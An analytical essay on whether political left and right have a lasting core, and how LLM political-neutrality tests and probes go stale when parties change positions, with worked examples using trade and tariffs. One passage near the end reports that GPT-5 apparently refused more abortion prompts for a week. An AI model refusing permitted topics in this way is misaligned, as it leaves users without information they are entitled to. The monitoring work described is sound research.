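Hyrum and Verlan Lewis, who wrote *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023), think left and right have no core. In Drago's *An interview with Hyrum and Verlan Lewis*, they contrast two theories. According to the "essentialist" theory, one underlying issue ties together people's positions on guns, taxes, abortion and everything else. That issue is usually said to be change, which the left favours and the right opposes. According to their own "social" theory, people first join a group, then adopt its positions, and only afterwards invent a story about why those positions belong together.

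Verlan Lewis and his brother cite positions that have changed sides as part of their evidence that no deep principle unites the left or the right. In a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had interviewed them both, Verlan Lewis points out that the original French left of the 1780s opposed the monarchy and favoured markets. He also argues that views on issues such as gun control and taxes correlate only among people who know what "left" and "right" currently stand for. If a deep principle linked these views, they should also correlate among people who have never learned the labels.

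This is the Lewises' best evidence, but people who don't know the labels probably pay little attention to politics, so they may answer survey questions almost at random. Their answers would then correlate weakly even if a core existed.

Political scientist David Karol's review *Our Common Bonds* (2023) makes the best case for some lasting structure. Across Western countries, most parties that favour more redistribution have also been more supportive of LGBTQ rights, although the Lewises see no inherent connection between the two. In the United States, most of the conservatism William F. Buckley promoted in the 1950s survives, including its hostility to unions and the welfare state. Karol also finds mistakes in the Lewises' history. They write that Barry Goldwater favoured abortion rights and that Ronald Reagan took the opposite position, but Goldwater didn't address abortion in his 1964 campaign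 and opposed it in his last Senate race.

The cross-national pattern isn't decisive either, since parties in different countries copy one another. Karol thinks ideologies change, mostly gradually, and suspects that the idea of a single unchanging essence is a straw man. He attributes part of the continuity to parties' lasting ties to groups such as business lobbies and Protestants. Parties may also pursue the same values by new means when conditions change.

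The two sides are closer than the book's title suggests. Verlan Lewis accepts that some positions belong together logically, such as support for free markets at home and for free trade abroad. He denies only that such small clusters add up to a left and a right. This pair of views was more common among "liberals" in mid-19th-century England and among "conservatives" in mid-20th-century America. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Myth of Left and Right*, Caplan considers the social theory 85% true, while the Lewises insist it is 100% true. Verlan Lewis compares partial belief in a core to thinking that the sun goes round the earth 15% of the time. The comparison seems unfair, because a correlation between opinions can have several causes, whereas only one of two bodies can be at the centre.

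### What "stale" means on each view

Suppose someone fits a probe for "right-wing" text while Republicans oppose tariffs, and the party later supports them. Whether the probe is then stale depends on what "right-wing" refers to:

| View of "right" | Is the probe stale on tariffs? |
|---|---|
| A principle, such as limiting the government's role in the economy | No, the party has moved away from the right on this issue |
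| Whatever the group on the right now supports | Yes, as soon as the group changes its position |
| A coalition whose positions mostly persist | Perhaps, but the probe should still work on most other issues |

The first answer needs a core that is specific enough to apply, and "opposition to change" is too vague. It would make new tariffs left-wing because they depart from decades of low ones, but also right-wing because they restore an older American policy.

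If the second answer is right, every probe for "left" or "right" is tied to a particular date, even if its user never mentions one. The third answer matches how probes are likely to fail in practice, one issue at a time. Checking each issue separately makes sense on all three views, so a probe's user can do it without settling the philosophical dispute.

### How neutrality tests choose their sides

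Tests of political neutrality must define two sides before they can measure a model's distance from either. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoid the word "bias" because it implies a neutral point, and they consider political neutrality poorly defined. Instead, they compare 43 models with politicians, judges and voters.

The comparison with politicians used 1,221 votes by 1,327 members of Congress from the 110th to the 119th Congresses (January 2007 onwards). Each model was told to pretend to be a member of the House and vote on the same bills. W-NOMINATE, a relative of DW-NOMINATE, then placed models and politicians on a shared map whose two sides were determined by who voted with whom.

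Pooling so many years can distort the result if an issue changes sides. A model that supports free trade in every answer might vote with most Republicans on a 2007 trade bill and with most Democrats on a 2025 one. The map would count one vote towards each side, and the model would look moderate on trade although its position never moved. Trade would have to make up a large share of the votes for this to affect the overall result much. But Aldahoul and colleagues found the models fairly moderate on the main partisan dimension, and their data can't show how much of that comes from issues that changed sides.

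For the comparison with voters, they used 46 questions from a large 2022 survey and found every model on the Democratic side. To measure how consistent each model was, they coded conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1 and computed the variance. If a share p of the answers is conservative, this equals

variance = 4p(1 − p)

A model that gives the liberal answer to all 46 questions has a variance of 0. If the liberal and conservative answers to three questions later swap and the researchers update the coding, 3 of the model's 46 answers will count as conservative and its variance will rise to 0.24. The model would seem less consistent even though its answers hadn't changed. For comparison, the median voter's variance was about 0.79 and the models' average was 0.60.

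Developers' tests depend more directly on people's judgement of what each side sounds like. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from major US party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. A language model scores the tested model's answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and personal political opinions. The prompts and the reference answers used in grading therefore reflect the American parties of about 2025.

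Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make similar requests from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes the topics as ones that commonly arise in US politics "today". A grading model either picks the better answer or rates both as similarly helpful, and only the latter counts as even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that the test doesn't "anticipate future changes in political debates."

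Word lists can also go out of date. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared models' writing with 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress. This kind of measure worked well on news articles from 2017 to 2023, where it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant. But a 2010 study using the same approach relied on phrases such as "war on terror" for Republicans and "Iraq war" for Democrats, which would identify few speakers now.

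### A fixed pair after a party changes position

Here is an invented pair of prompts from the Bush years:

- Write an essay on why Republicans are right to support free trade.
- Write an essay on why Democrats are right to protect American industry from imports.

At first, both prompts describe the parties reasonably well, and a model writes two equally good essays. Then Republicans turn to tariffs while Democrats remain divided. A model trained on recent text now begins the first essay by noting that the party has changed its position, and it hedges the rest. The grader prefers the second essay, so the pair counts as a failure of even-handedness, and a reader would conclude that the model favours Democrats.

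If 94 of 100 pairs were even-handed before and five of those go wrong in this way, the score falls to 89%. That drop equals the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%) and GPT-5 (89%) in Anthropic's results. A model trained only on the old positions would write both essays without comment and keep its 94%, so the more up-to-date model would appear more biased.

Prompts that name only the policy avoid this problem. A model that argues equally well for and against tariffs is even-handed whichever party supports them. But calling an imbalance Republican or Democratic still requires specifying a date. A model that argues better against tariffs leans Republican by 2006 standards and Democratic by 2022 standards.

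Outsiders can look for aged pairs only if they can see the prompts. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for a lack of transparency. The criticism is fairer to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions.

Another option is to let current partisans define the sides. Harrison (2025) reports that in a Stanford study, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. Such ratings follow current usage, but researchers have to collect them again for each new measurement, and a change in the ratings could reflect a change in the raters rather than the models.

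### Measuring again and again

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that occasional tests aren't enough and that researchers should put the same questions to many models every day or week and save the answers. Their reasons are that chatbots change without notice, most answers disappear, models sit inside larger software systems, and answers increasingly depend on the user. Researchers can't go back and ask last year's chatbot a question they didn't think of at the time.

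Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, runs queries on hundreds of topics each week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more prompts about abortion, and the refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler say such observations can't prove what caused a change.

They recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, because a model's answers vary. With 300 topics, 20 repeats and five models, a weekly programme would collect about 1.6 million answers a year. They therefore call for shared infrastructure, cheaper access for researchers, and legal protection against companies that object.

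Repeating a test works best with fixed wording. Brookings reused the prompts from a 2024 study, so it could report that the chatbot Grok had moved to the right on one political quiz, though a second quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". But fixed wording can also go out of date, as the invented trade pair did. The procedure for monitoring probes would also suit neutrality tests, since it uses fixed texts, new texts and dated labels. Recalculating old results under new labels would distinguish a change in the model from a change in the party.
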